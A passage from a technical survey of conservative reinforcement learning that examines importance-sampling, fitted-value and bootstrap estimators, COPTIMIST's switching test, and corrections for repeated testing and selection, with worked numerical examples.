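w(τ) = q(τ | π) / Φ(τ), where Φ(τ) = [ q(τ | π₁) + … + q(τ | π_{k−1}) ] / (k − 1).

The transition probabilities still cancel, because every term contains the same ones. Suppose a second past policy chose A and B with probability 0.5 each, and each past policy supplied half of the episodes. A single B step now has a weight of 0.8/0.3 = 2.67. Ten B steps have a weight of 220, which is 0.8¹⁰ divided by the average of 0.1¹⁰ and 0.5¹⁰.

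| Source of the data | Weight of one B step | Weight of ten B steps | d₂ for ten steps | Effective episodes per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 8 | 1.07 billion | 120 million | 0.000008 |
| Second policy | 1.6 | 110 | 21.6 | 46 |
| Both, in equal parts | 2.67 | 220 | 43.3 | 23 |

The pool of 1,000 ten-step episodes has an effective sample size of 23, the same as the second policy's 500 episodes alone. The first policy's episodes add almost nothing, but they do no harm. If the learner had instead averaged separate estimates from each policy's data, the result would still include the weight of a billion.

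Data from varied past policies helps because only one of those policies has to make an episode reasonably likely. A conservative learner starts with little variety, since most of its early episodes come from the baseline. Pooling doesn't prevent the loss of information as episodes get longer, but only slows it. For episodes of twenty steps, the same pool of 1,000 provides about as much information as one episode from the candidate.

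### Truncation and the switching test

COPTIMIST adds the conservative condition to OPTIMIST, an optimistic algorithm from *Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* (Papini, Metelli and colleagues, 2019). Both algorithms cap the weights at a threshold C. With n = k − 1 past episodes, the estimate is

V̂_k(π) = (1/n) · [ min{C, w(τ₁)} f(τ₁) + … + min{C, w(τ_n)} f(τ_n) ].

Capping the weights lowers the variance, because no single episode can dominate the average, but it introduces a bias. If total rewards are never negative, the bias is always downwards, which is safe for a pessimistic estimate. If some are negative, the learner must first shift them all upwards until none is, because capping the weight of an episode with a negative total would raise the estimate.

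More data allow a higher threshold. In the usual version, the threshold and the margin of error are

C = √( n d₂ / ln(1/δ) )

β_k(π) = f_max · (√2 + 4/3) · √( d₂ ln(1/δ) / n ).

For the pool of 1,000 ten-step episodes, with total rewards between 0 and 10 and δ = 0.05 for a single estimate, the threshold is 120. It cuts the weight of an episode with ten B steps from 220 to 120 and leaves all other weights unchanged. This lowers the estimate by at most 0.5 on average, but it also reduces the most that one episode can move the estimate from 2.2 to 1.2. With more than about 3,300 episodes, the threshold exceeds 220 and the bias disappears.

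The margin is 9.9 after 1,000 episodes, which is almost the whole range of possible rewards, and 3.1 after 10,000. A wide margin is reasonable here because episodes with ten B steps make up 11% of the candidate's behaviour, but there is only a 39% chance that the pool of 1,000 contains at least one.

COPTIMIST proposes the policy with the highest V̂_k(π) + β_k(π). It then runs this policy if

[ V̂_k(π₁) − β_k(π₁) ] + … + [ V̂_k(π_k) − β_k(π_k) ] ≥ (1 − α) · k · V(π_b),

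and the baseline otherwise. The learner re-estimates every past policy with all the data so far, including the baseline episodes. In the formula it subtracts a margin for baseline episodes too, although the proof counts them at their known value, V(π_b).

The margin is also wider than necessary. Papini and colleagues prove that √2 + 1/3 is enough for the lower bound, because truncation already lowers the estimate. Only the upper bound needs the larger constant. *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* (Azize and Gaizi, 2021), which presents an earlier version of the algorithm, uses the smaller constant for the safety test. In the example, the smaller constant reduces the margin from 9.9 to 6.3 without extra data.

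A more serious problem for the margin's validity is that the theorem behind it assumes independent episodes from policies fixed in advance, but a learner chooses its policies from earlier results. *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence* (2025) calls the resulting error in the balance heuristic a cross-time bias. Suppose every episode has one step and pays 1, so every policy is worth 1. The first policy picks A or B with equal probability, and the second picks the action not taken in the first episode with probability 0.9. For a candidate that picks A or B with equal probability, the pooled estimate after two episodes averages 1.24. The first episode's weight is too high because its denominator includes the second policy, which the learner designed to avoid the first episode's action. Two episodes are an extreme case, but overestimates are the dangerous kind of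 error in a safety test because they can let an unsafe policy pass.

*Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence* avoids this bias by comparing each episode only with the policy that collected it. To keep the weights small, it replaces w with 1/((1 − λ)/w + λ), which never exceeds 1/λ. With λ = 0.1, a weight of 8 becomes 4.7 and a weight of a billion becomes 10. The method uses these weights to compute the direction in which to adjust a policy, so it does not provide the lower bound a switching test needs.

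### The overlap assumption and regret

The margin is finite only if d₂ is finite, so Daoudi and colleagues assume that d₂ stays below some bound v for every policy in the class and every possible history of earlier policies. They state this assumption in terms of the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. In its usual version, this divergence is the logarithm of d₂.

The manager's rule in the shop violates this assumption. It never raises the stock above four units, so some episodes of a candidate that stocks six have probability zero under the manager's rule. More generally, two policies that each pick one fixed action per state overlap only if they agree in every state they reach. All the policies in the class, including the baseline, therefore usually have to choose their actions or their parameters partly at random.

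Metelli and colleagues show that this kind of assumption is strong. If d₂ is finite for every pair of policies in a finite class, a greedy learner that always runs the policy with the highest estimate has regret bounded by a constant. The learner does not have to explore deliberately, because running any policy provides information about all the others. If some pairs do not overlap, the greedy learner's regret can grow linearly with the number of episodes.

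Under the overlap assumption, COPTIMIST's regret over K episodes is of order √K for a finite class of policies, and √(dK) for a class with d continuous parameters, up to logarithms. The second result also requires that small changes in the parameters cause only small changes in value. The argument for counting baseline episodes is the same as for conservative UCB-VI, and it gives a number of order

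f_max² · v · ln(1/δ) / ( κ (κ + Δ₀) ),

where κ is α V(π_b) and Δ₀ is the gap between the best policy and the baseline. The printed theorem has v² instead of v, but the proof supports the smaller power.

This formula does not depend on the number of states or actions, so it also covers continuous problems. But v can be as large as the factors it replaces. Because v has to cover a history in which only the most different policy has run, it is at least 120 million in the ten-step example, rather than 43. With a baseline value of 5, α = 0.1 and a gap of 2, the proof's constants give a bound of about 900 billion baseline episodes.

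### The gridworld, mountain car and inventory experiments

In their two COPTIMIST experiments, Daoudi and colleagues avoided multiplying action probabilities. At the start of each episode, the learner draws a policy's parameters from a normal distribution, whose mean it learns, and follows that policy until the episode ends. Once the parameters are drawn, the rest of the episode has the same probability whichever distribution they came from, so the weight is a single ratio of densities regardless of the horizon.

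This also makes d₂ easy to compute. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, d₂ is exp(x²/σ²), where x is the distance between their means. d₂ is about 2.7 when the means are one standard deviation apart and about 8,100 when they are three apart. When policies randomise their actions instead, the learner has to estimate d₂ from samples, which Papini and colleagues note would invalidate their guarantee. But when the learner draws parameters, the safety condition covers only the average over the draw. An unlucky draw can produce a policy much worse than the floor, and the learner will follow it for a whole episode.

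The first experiment, mentioned earlier, compared COPTIMIST with conservative UCB-VI in a gridworld, with α = 0.1. COPTIMIST's policies all take the optimal action with some probability p and otherwise pick another action. Neither algorithm ever violated the condition, but COPTIMIST had higher regret, even though it only had to find a good value of p while conservative UCB-VI had to learn the layout of the grid. COPTIMIST learned faster with a larger standard deviation, because the distributions overlapped more.

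The second experiment was Continuous MountainCar, in which a weak car must swing back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. Episodes lasted up to 300 steps, and the policies had two parameters. The baseline was a half-trained policy with an expected return of 17 per episode, and α was 0.5, so the floor was 8.5 per episode.

With the theorem's margins, learning was too slow to be useful. Daoudi and colleagues first capped the margin at 100, and it was still 100 after 5,000 episodes. The learner found good policies but rarely ran them. Suppose a candidate has an estimated value of 17, the same as the baseline's. Subtracting the margin gives a pessimistic value of −83, which is 91.5 below the floor. Each baseline episode adds 8.5 to the budget, so the learner must run the baseline eleven times before it can try this candidate.

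Capping the margin at 20 reduces the wait in this example to two episodes. With this cap, COPTIMIST performed almost as well as unprotected OPTIMIST and never violated the condition, whereas OPTIMIST learned faster but was below the floor for some time. The theorem does not cover the capped run, because subtracting 20 instead of the required 100 does not give a lower bound that holds with a known probability. The result suggests that the theoretical margins are much wider than this task needs, but it is weak evidence about stricter settings, since α = 0.5 allows the learner to lose half of the baseline's reward.

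Capping the margins also changes how the learner explores. When every policy has the same capped margin, adding it does not affect the ranking, so the "optimistic" policy is the one with the highest estimate. The learner is then greedy, which can still work if the policies overlap enough.

Azize and Gaizi tried their version on the inventory problem, with α = 0.1 and the same baseline rule of topping up to four units. The best rule tops the stock up to six once it falls below three, but the software they adapted used linear policies, which cannot represent a threshold rule. Over 10,000 steps, unprotected OPTIMIST did worse than the baseline and kept losing reward at a steady rate, while the conservative version stayed close to the baseline. Its test therefore limited the damage from a badly chosen class of policies, but could not make the learner better than that class allowed.

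### Marginalised importance sampling

Some problems require weights on individual actions, for example when the records come from an older system that randomised its actions. One improvement, per-decision importance sampling, weights each reward only by the actions up to that step, because later actions cannot affect it. Rewards near the end of a long episode still have long products as weights.

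Xie, Ma and Wang (2019), in *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling*, go further. In a Markov decision process, it doesn't matter how the process reached its current state, so a single ratio can replace the product of earlier ratios:

(probability that the candidate is in state s at step t) / (probability that the past policy is in state s at step t).

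The learner can count how often the past policy was in each state at each step. To estimate the same probabilities for the candidate, it starts from the known distribution of first states. At each step, it then reweights each recorded transition by one action ratio to estimate where the candidate would go next.

Suppose the actions in the earlier example affect only the rewards and not the next state. All the state ratios are then 1, and the largest weight on any reward is 8 instead of a billion. But if the state includes a record of every action so far, the state ratio equals the full product and the method gives no improvement. The method helps when different sequences of actions lead to the same states.

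Xie and colleagues prove that when the state and action ratios are bounded, the mean squared error grows only polynomially with the horizon H, because the errors from each step add up instead of multiplying. This bound is within a factor of H of the best possible.

Per-decision weights and state ratios do not always reduce variance over short horizons. Liu and colleagues constructed a two-step problem in which the variance is 0.23 for whole-episode weights, 0.27 for per-decision weights and 0.32 for state ratios, even when the state ratios are exact. Errors at different steps can partly cancel, and changing the weights can remove this cancellation. They also give conditions under which the whole-episode variance grows exponentially with the horizon, while the per-decision and state-ratio variances grow only with its square.

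State ratios are also harder to obtain than action ratios. They usually have to be estimated even when the learner knows every past action probability, as *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy in Off-Policy Evaluation* (2025) points out. When there are few states, the learner can estimate the ratios by counting. When there are very many, no method can avoid an exponential dependence on the horizon without further assumptions, according to *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025). *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes methods that make such assumptions and fit the ratios with a flexible function, often together with a value function.

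A switching test needs a lower bound as well as a good estimate. The learner cannot get this bound by subtracting the error in Xie and colleagues' formula from the estimate, because the formula contains the candidate's true state probabilities and values, which the learner does not know. Weights also remain large in states that the candidate visits often but past policies rarely reached. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) describes this problem for operational logs. For neural-network policies, Daoudi and colleagues replaced importance sampling with fitted value functions.

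### Repeated redeployment from pooled logs

For one-step problems, *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (Haddouche and Sakhi, 2026) gives a lower bound that stays valid when each policy depends on earlier data. In its setting, a system sees a context, such as a visitor's profile, picks an action and receives a reward between 0 and 1. From time to time, the system retrains on all its past logs and deploys a new policy.

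Logarithmic smoothing replaces the usual weighted reward, r · π(a | x) / μ(a | x), with

( π(a | x) / λ ) · ln( 1 + λ r / μ(a | x) ),

where μ is the policy that collected the record and λ is a positive number. The result is never higher than the usual weighted reward, and the difference is small when μ chose the action often. With λ = 0.1 and a reward of 1, an action that the candidate takes with probability 0.8 counts as 5.5 instead of 8 if μ took it with probability 0.1. If μ took it with probability 0.001, it counts as 37 instead of 800.

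With N records in total, the policy's value is at least

average smoothed reward − [ KL + ln(1/δ) ] / (λN).

KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the candidate differs from a reference chosen before any data arrived. With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds simultaneously for all policies and after every redeployment. It does not require overlap, because actions that past policies never took add nothing to the average.

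Haddouche and Sakhi deploy the policy with the highest lower bound, without comparing it with a baseline. However, the same bound could supply the pessimistic values in a conservative test for one-step problems. Their second version bounds the difference between a new policy and the average of the policies already deployed, and leads to faster learning.

Both versions were tested on image classification, with each image treated as a context and each label as an action. The correct label earned a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and a wrong label earned it with probability 0.2. The first policy chose labels at random, and the total number of records was the same however often the system redeployed.

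| Number of updates | Ten-label task (MNIST), first version | Second version | Hundred-label task (CIFAR100), first version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.674 | 0.678 | 0.197 | 0.207 |
| 10 | 0.782 | 0.791 | 0.406 | 0.455 |
| 100 | 0.781 | 0.789 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

Random guessing among a hundred labels earns 0.206 on average, so a single update from random logs achieved essentially nothing on the harder task. A hundred updates with the same number of records more than doubled the reward. Each new policy chose the correct labels more often, so its records were more informative about later policies.

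## Estimating policies with fitted value functions

COPTIMIST's margins depend on a bound on how much the policies differ, and this bound is hard to compute for neural networks. Daoudi and colleagues therefore estimate values by regression for larger problems.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

The Q-value Q_h(s, a) is the expected reward from step h to the end of the episode if the learner takes action a in state s and then follows the candidate policy. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimates Q-values backwards from the last step, starting from Q̂_{H+1} = 0. At each step, the learner computes a target for every recorded transition:

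target = reward + average of Q̂_{h+1}(next state, a′) over the candidate's actions a′.

It then fits a function Q̂_h, such as a linear formula or a neural network, that predicts the target from the state and action. The estimate of the candidate's value is the average of Q̂_1 over the starting states and the candidate's first actions.

In the earlier example, the past policy picks A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, the candidate picks them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and actions affect only the rewards. Suppose A's average reward is 0.4 and B's is 0.6. At step 10, the regression recovers these averages, and the candidate's expected reward is 0.56. At step 9, the learner adds 0.56 to every reward, which gives Q-values of 0.96 and 1.16 and an average of 1.12 for the candidate. Repeating this back to step 1 gives an estimate of 5.6.

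A thousand ten-step episodes contain about a thousand uses of B. If rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 and each regression uses the transitions from all steps, the standard error is only about 0.13. Whole-episode importance sampling would almost always give an estimate close to zero. FQE does better because it needs only individual transitions, and it doesn't require the past policy's action probabilities.

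The disadvantage is that the estimate depends on the class of functions the learner fits. Hao, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference*, assume policy completeness, which means that a backward step from any function in the class gives another function in it. They cite a proof that a class can contain the true Q-values and still not allow efficient evaluation. They show that FQE's variance approaches the lowest possible for an unbiased estimator as the data grow, provided that the functions are linear and satisfy the assumption, and that the data cover every direction of the features.

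### A learner, an evaluator and a measure of uncertainty

The scheme of Daoudi and colleagues has three parts: a learner that proposes a candidate policy, an evaluator that estimates its value from past data, and a measure of uncertainty that makes the estimate pessimistic. The switching test then works as before. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can be the learner, though preferably one that can learn from the baseline's data as well as its own.

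This flexibility removes the earlier limits on the number of baseline episodes, which relied on optimistic candidates and shrinking confidence intervals. Without those limits, the learner might never stop falling back on the baseline.

FQE also has to fit a separate set of Q-values for each policy. Re-evaluating every past candidate before each episode would take a lot of computation with neural networks. In one of their algorithms, Daoudi and colleagues evaluate only the new candidate and keep the estimates for earlier ones.

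### Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap measures uncertainty by resampling the data. The learner draws K episodes with replacement from the K recorded ones, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It runs FQE on this new data set and repeats the process, perhaps a hundred times. The differences between the new estimates and the original one indicate how far the original may be from the policy's true value.

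If only 2.5% of the new estimates exceed the original estimate v̂ by more than q, the lower bound is v̂ − q. For example, if v̂ is 10 and 2.5% of the new estimates are above 12, the lower bound is 8. The high estimates determine the lower bound because they indicate how much FQE can overestimate.

Hao and colleagues argue that the learner must resample whole episodes, because transitions within an episode depend on one another. In a gridworld with a cliff, resampling episodes closely reproduced the true distribution of errors, while resampling single transitions gave an irregular and incorrect one. *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (2022) resamples episodes for the same reason. But the pseudocode of Daoudi and colleagues resamples single transitions, so the proof by Hao and colleagues does not apply to their procedure.

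A learner could also use the bootstrap more efficiently. The switching test needs a lower bound on the total value of many policies, but Daoudi and colleagues add up a separate lower bound for each. If a hundred estimates had independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, subtracting 1.96 from each would lower the total by 196, when subtracting 19.6 from the sum would be enough. Estimates from the same data usually have correlated errors, so the real difference would be smaller. Hao and colleagues show that a learner can measure this correlation with the same resamples.

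### What "asymptotic" means here

Bootstrap intervals are valid only asymptotically, as the number of recorded episodes grows. A policy's gain is also an asymptotic quantity, but it is defined as the number of steps grows. With too few episodes, FQE can estimate the right quantity, the value of a ten-step episode, and still produce intervals that fail to contain it too often.

The neural-network experiments of Daoudi and colleagues also depart from the finite-episode condition, because they use discounted values over an infinite horizon, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. With γ = 0.99, the earlier candidate that moves slowly from state A to state B has a discounted value of 90.8, compared with 50 for the baseline. The candidate would therefore pass a test on discounted values, just as it would pass a test on gains, even though it earns less than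 the baseline in ten-step episodes.

The shortage of episodes is most serious at the start of learning, when a conservative learner may test its first candidate policy after only five. *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kostrikov and Nachum, 2020) shows that bootstrap intervals for FQE are generally too narrow for any finite amount of data. With a single record, every resample is identical and the interval has zero width. In a small gridworld, the intervals missed the true value far too often with fewer than 50 episodes. Hao and colleagues also found intervals too narrow with ten episodes and recommend using more than 50.

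More episodes from the baseline do not help. Kostrikov and Nachum's proof requires the data to include every state and action that the candidate would visit, each with at least some minimum probability. They note that this is almost never true when states or actions are continuous.

Two remedies have been proposed. The first widens the intervals by adding two copies of the data, one with higher rewards and one with lower rewards. To guarantee enough width when γ = 0.99, the rewards would have to shift by about 122 times the largest possible reward. In the gridworld, a shift of a quarter of the rewards' standard deviation brought coverage close to the intended level. The second remedy is weight decay, which keeps the network's weights small. Without it, some intervals in simulated robot tasks were so inaccurate that they fell outside the plots. But weight decay biases the estimate, so the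 interval around it may not contain the true value.

### The spread of an ensemble

Daoudi and colleagues also try a simpler measure. They fit several value functions to random subsets of the data and compute

pessimistic value = mean of the estimates − λ × their standard deviation.

Suppose five evaluators give values of 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so the pessimistic value is 8.6 for λ = 1 and 2.9 for λ = 5. If the baseline has a value of 10 and α is 0.2, the candidate can run immediately when λ = 1 but must wait for three baseline episodes when λ = 5.

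No value of λ corresponds to a known error probability. With only five evaluators, the standard deviation is uncertain. If the evaluators' errors were independent and normally distributed, the measured standard deviation would be less than half the true value about 13% of the time. Kostrikov and Nachum report that ensembles trained on the full data set, without resampling, gave poor confidence intervals.

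A more basic problem is that the evaluators' estimates can agree and all be wrong. Suppose monthly demand in the shop is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 6, and the shop has 200 months of records for each stock level from zero to four. A straight line fitted to these records predicts average sales of 4.0 units when six are in stock. The true average is 3.0. The line overestimates it because each extra unit of stock adds less to sales than the one before. Five lines fitted to different resamples would all predict close to 4.0, with a standard deviation of about 0.12. Even with λ = 5, the pessimistic value is 3.4, which is still too high. More data for the same stock levels would make the lines agree more closely without correcting the error.

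The bootstrap has the same weakness, because it repeats the same kind of regression on every resample.

### The CartPole, Hopper and Cheetah experiments

Daoudi and colleagues first tested the bootstrap version on CartPole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. The learner was a deep Q-network (DQN), which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, and the baseline was a half-trained DQN. Averaged over three runs, ordinary DQN's performance fell far below the floor at first. The conservative version stayed close to the baseline's performance early on and still reached the maximum reward.

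The next tests used two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the running Cheetah. The learner was soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous actions. The ensemble had five evaluators, and α was 0.2. The test used an optimistic estimate of the baseline's value to allow for error. Daoudi and colleagues set λ to 5 for Cheetah but only 1 for Hopper, because Hopper needed more exploration to learn well.

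SAC was safe most of the time in these tests, but not always. Daoudi and colleagues found that the pessimistic estimates could still be too high, and that a fully conservative learner needed a stricter floor:

total pessimistic value ≥ (1 − α_r α) × total baseline value,

where α_r is between 0 and 1. With α_r = 0.5, for example, the learner must keep 90% of the baseline's value instead of 80%. This correction has a limit, because even as α_r approaches zero, the test requires no more than the baseline's full value. If the baseline's value is known and α is 0.2, the stricter floor can only compensate for estimates that are up to 25% too high.

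These experiments suggest that the scheme can prevent much of the early loss. They are weaker evidence that it can keep a promised floor, since an average over three runs can hide a violation in one of them. Choosing λ is also a problem in practice, because an operator who has to try several values on the real system may break the condition while looking for a safe one.

### Choosing how pessimistic to be

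*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a similar choice in learners that train first on records and then on the real task. Such learners often maximise predicted reward minus λ times the model's uncertainty. In four comparisons with simulated robots, pessimistic policies averaged 86.2 after further training on the same task and optimistic ones averaged 57.2, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert performance. When gravity, friction, noise and rewards changed, optimistic policies scored 68.2 and pessimistic ones 33.8.

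Here λ affects which policy the learner trains, while in the switching test it affects whether that policy may run. The results are a reason to choose λ separately for each. An optimistic learner may be useful after the task changes, but the switching test should not become more lenient to accommodate it.

The proposed method, HiP3, keeps several policies with different degrees of optimism and chooses among them during further training. On four of the changed tasks, ranking the initial policies with FQE instead of trial runs lowered the final average score only from 82.1 to 78.4. However, ranking requires only a roughly correct order, while a switching test needs a lower bound on a policy's value. Data collected before the task changed provide that bound only for the old task.

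HiP3 has no conservative guarantee, and its performance fell when further training began. In 24 runs, performance took a median of 12,000 steps, and at most 38,000, to return to its initial level. The paper suggests keeping the original policy as a fallback, and a conservative test would determine when to use it.

### Intervals from synthetic episodes

When records are scarce, a learner can train a generative model on them and use it to produce synthetic episodes. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, present two methods that try to account for the model's errors. Their DR-PPI method estimates a policy's average value as

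average return of synthetic episodes + average of (reweighted real return − model's return from the same starting state).

Suppose the candidate policy earns 12 on average in synthetic episodes, but the reweighted real returns are 3 lower than the model predicts. The estimate is then 12 - 3 = 9. Estimators that combine a model with a reweighted correction are called doubly robust.

The correction still uses importance weights. Over long episodes, most weights are close to zero, so in most data sets the correction nearly cancels the model's estimate. Mandyam and colleagues sometimes cap the largest weights, but their theory does not account for the resulting bias. The intervals are also valid only as the numbers of real and synthetic episodes grow without limit.

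The other method, CP-Gen, gives an interval for each starting state, which would be useful when episodes begin in different states. It compares real and synthetic episodes from similar starting states, finds a range that contains, for example, 90% of the differences in return, and adds this range to the model's estimate. Mandyam and colleagues prove that the coverage is correct up to an error term.

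However, a range that contains most individual differences may not contain their average. Suppose the model predicts the return exactly in 97% of episodes but misses a failure that lowers the return by 100 in the other 3%. The 90% range then contains only zero, although the policy's true value is 3 lower than the model predicts. A policy with rare failures could therefore pass a switching test that used this range, however severe those failures were.

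Mandyam and colleagues found that their intervals consistently covered the true values in tests on inventory, robotics and sepsis simulators and on hospital records. These results support the methods on these tasks but do not rule out failures of this kind.

### Separate data for training and testing

The scheme of Daoudi and colleagues can use the same data to train a candidate policy and evaluate it, so a few lucky rewards may lead the learner to choose a policy and also raise its estimated value. Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*, avoid this by splitting the data. In each round, they collect 300 episodes from an existing controller, train a new policy on 20 and test it on the other 280. They consider the policy ready to deploy once the 95% bootstrap lower bound on its value exceeds the controller's estimated value. They call this check approximate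 because its error rate may be higher than 5%.

In a version of the MountainCar task, importance sampling failed to detect that the new policies were better than the controller. A model-based estimator and a doubly robust one both detected the improvement, in the fourth round when the learner was a variant of DQN. The controller took random actions 30% of the time, so its records included actions that a more consistent baseline might never have taken.

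Radi and colleagues use new test data in every round because repeated tests on the same data make the stated error probability too low. Using new data is practical when each check can wait for hundreds of episodes. A conservative learner checks its policies before every episode and has to reuse its data, so it needs a correction for repeated testing.

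## Keeping the error probability valid over many tests

Each time a learner computes a 95% lower bound, the bound has up to a 5% chance of being too high. If the learner tests twenty unsafe candidates and the errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of them can reach 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A conservative learner may run thousands of tests.

These tests share most of their data, so their errors are correlated, which lowers the risk of at least one error but doesn't remove it. Suppose a learner computes a two-sided 95% interval for the mean of a normal distribution after each of twenty equal batches, using all its data so far. At least one of the intervals misses the true mean about 25% of the time.

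A learner that can choose when to stop may have a much higher error probability. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) consider a process with one uncertain step, which succeeds with unknown probability p. As the number of samples n grows, the error of the estimate repeatedly exceeds any fixed multiple of 1/√n. A learner that kept sampling until its interval excluded p would therefore be certain to stop eventually. They also found that six of seven earlier methods with the same structure used the full error probability at every check, which invalidates their proofs.

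The other problem is selection, because the learner uses the same data to choose a candidate and to test it. Suppose 100 policies are each worth 5, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is about 7.5 on average. Subtracting 1.64 for a 95% lower bound leaves 5.9, which is still above the true value of 5. The bound for the policy with the highest estimate is wrong 99.4% of the time, compared with 5% for a policy picked in advance.

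### Dividing up the error probability

The simplest remedy is a union bound. The probability that at least one of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not they are independent. A learner that plans 1,000 tests can allow each one an error probability of 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005, which keeps the total at 5% or less. In a Hoeffding-type interval, the margin is proportional to √ln(1/δ), so it becomes

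√( ln 20,000 / ln 20 ) ≈ 1.8

times as wide. For a million tests the factor is only 2.4.

If the number of tests is unknown, the learner can give test k an error probability of 6δ/(π²k²), because these probabilities add up to δ over infinitely many tests. The margin for the thousandth test is then 2.4 times as wide as for a single test. The probabilities should not shrink much faster than this, because if each were half the previous one, the thousandth margin would be 15 times as wide as for a single test.

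COPTIMIST uses shares that shrink with k². For a class of policies with d parameters, Daoudi and colleagues replace ln(1/δ) with

ln( π²K² / (6δ) ) + d · ln( 1 + dK² ).

The first term covers repeated tests over K episodes. The second covers selection and is the logarithm of the number of points in a fine grid over the parameters. Values change little between neighbouring points, so bounds at the grid points are enough for the whole class. With two parameters, 1,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, the sum is 46.3 instead of 3.0. In the earlier ten-step example, where no policy can earn more than 10, the margin would grow from 9.9 to 39.

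For a finite class of policies, the printed formula keeps only the first term. It should also include the natural logarithm of the number of policies, which is 4.6 for a hundred policies. Neither version corrects the cross-time bias in the pooled estimate.

The bootstrap and ensemble tests do not correct for repeated testing. A union bound would be hard to add to the bootstrap because an error probability of 0.00005 corresponds to one resample in 20,000, and the learner may draw only a hundred.

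### One bound for all policies

Conservative UCB-VI and CUCRL2 avoid the selection problem because the same reward and transition margins cover every policy. For conservative UCB-VI, Garcelon and colleagues apply a union bound over all combinations of state, action and episode. The gridworld has 12 × 4 × 3,000 = 144,000 such combinations, far fewer than the roughly 10⁷² policies that pick one action per state and step. The union bound makes the reward margins about 2.3 times as wide as they would be for a single use.

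In *Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Adaptively Collected Data*, Madhow, Qiao and colleagues (2023) show how selection affects the error when earlier results also determine which data the learner collects. They imagine a tape for each step, state and action, with the next states already written on it in random order. The learner's choices determine how far it reads along each tape, but not what the tape contains. A union bound over the possible numbers of visits is therefore enough to handle the adaptive data.

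For a policy fixed in advance, the main part of their error bound depends on how much the value of the next state varies. The bound that covers all deterministic policies at once replaces this variation with a factor of H√S, so it is at least √S times as large, or 3.5 times on the grid. A candidate chosen from the data needs the larger bound. Neither formula can be used directly as a switching test, because both contain the candidate's true probabilities of visiting each state.

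Madhow and colleagues also prove that, for any estimator, there is a case in which the data collection explores well on average over many runs but the error still exceeds 0.5 with a probability above one in four. A reliable margin therefore has to depend on the visits that actually occurred, as it does in conservative UCB-VI.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals [L_n, U_n] that satisfies

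P( L_n ≤ true value ≤ U_n for every n ≥ 1 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

With a confidence sequence, the learner can check the interval after every sample and stop at any time without invalidating the error probability. A union bound that gives each successive test a smaller share of the error probability produces one such sequence, but its intervals are wider than necessary because consecutive estimates use nearly the same data and tend to be wrong together.

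One improvement is to update the interval only when the number of samples has doubled. Ten updates cover 1,000 samples, so the margin at each update is only 1.3 times as wide as for an interval used once. Between updates, however, the learner may ignore up to half of its data. More refined methods update continuously, with margins that shrink as √(ln ln n / n) instead of √(ln n / n).

Kueffner and colleagues apply confidence sequences to multi-step processes with a finite number of states, where the learner knows which next states are possible but not their probabilities. The intervals give a lower bound on each backward step of the value calculation, which a pessimistic estimate of a candidate also needs. Their software needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best method, partly because it also used a new test and chose more carefully where to sample. The software looks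 for the best way to reach a goal and explores unsafe states freely. A conservative learner could use the same intervals but would have to use the candidate's actions in the calculation.

| Method | Correction for repeated tests | Correction for selection |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative UCB | Error shares that shrink with the number of plays | Union bound over actions |
| Conservative linear bandits | Confidence sequence for the weights | The same weights apply to all actions |
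| Conservative UCB-VI, CUCRL2 | Union bound over episodes or steps | Bounds on the model cover all policies |
| COPTIMIST | Error shares that shrink with k² | Grid over the policy class |
| Logarithmic smoothing | Bound valid after every redeployment | Bound valid for all policies |
| Bootstrap and ensemble tests | None | None |
| Radi and colleagues' approval test | None | New test data for each candidate |

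New data alone are not enough. Even when each test has the intended error probability, the chance of at least one false approval over twenty rounds can reach 64%, as the last row shows.

### Recomputing the values of past policies

The learner can safely re-evaluate past policies with later data as long as all the model bounds hold at once, even though it collected those data partly because of the policies' earlier results.

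The regret proof for CUCRL2 needs more than this, because it has to show that the estimates are close to the true values. One step adds up the terms

E[ u(next state) ] − u(next state),

where u is the difference between the optimistic and pessimistic values of a state. If the learner computed u before the step, each term is zero on average given everything that happened before. The running total is then a martingale, and its size grows only with the square root of the number of steps. If the learner recomputes u afterwards, u can depend on the next state, and the average may no longer be zero.

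For example, suppose the next state is B or C with equal probability, and u is 1 for one of them and 0 for the other. If u is fixed in advance, each term is +0.5 or −0.5, and the total after 10,000 steps is typically around ±50. If u were recomputed later and were always 0 for the state that occurred, every term would be +0.5 and the total would be 5,000. Recomputing u is unlikely to be this unfavourable in practice, but the proof has to rule it out.

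Keeping the highest lower bound so far for each policy avoids the problem. If a test fails with the highest bounds, it would also have failed with the stored bounds, so the proof can use the stored bounds to count the baseline steps while the learner benefits from the newer data.

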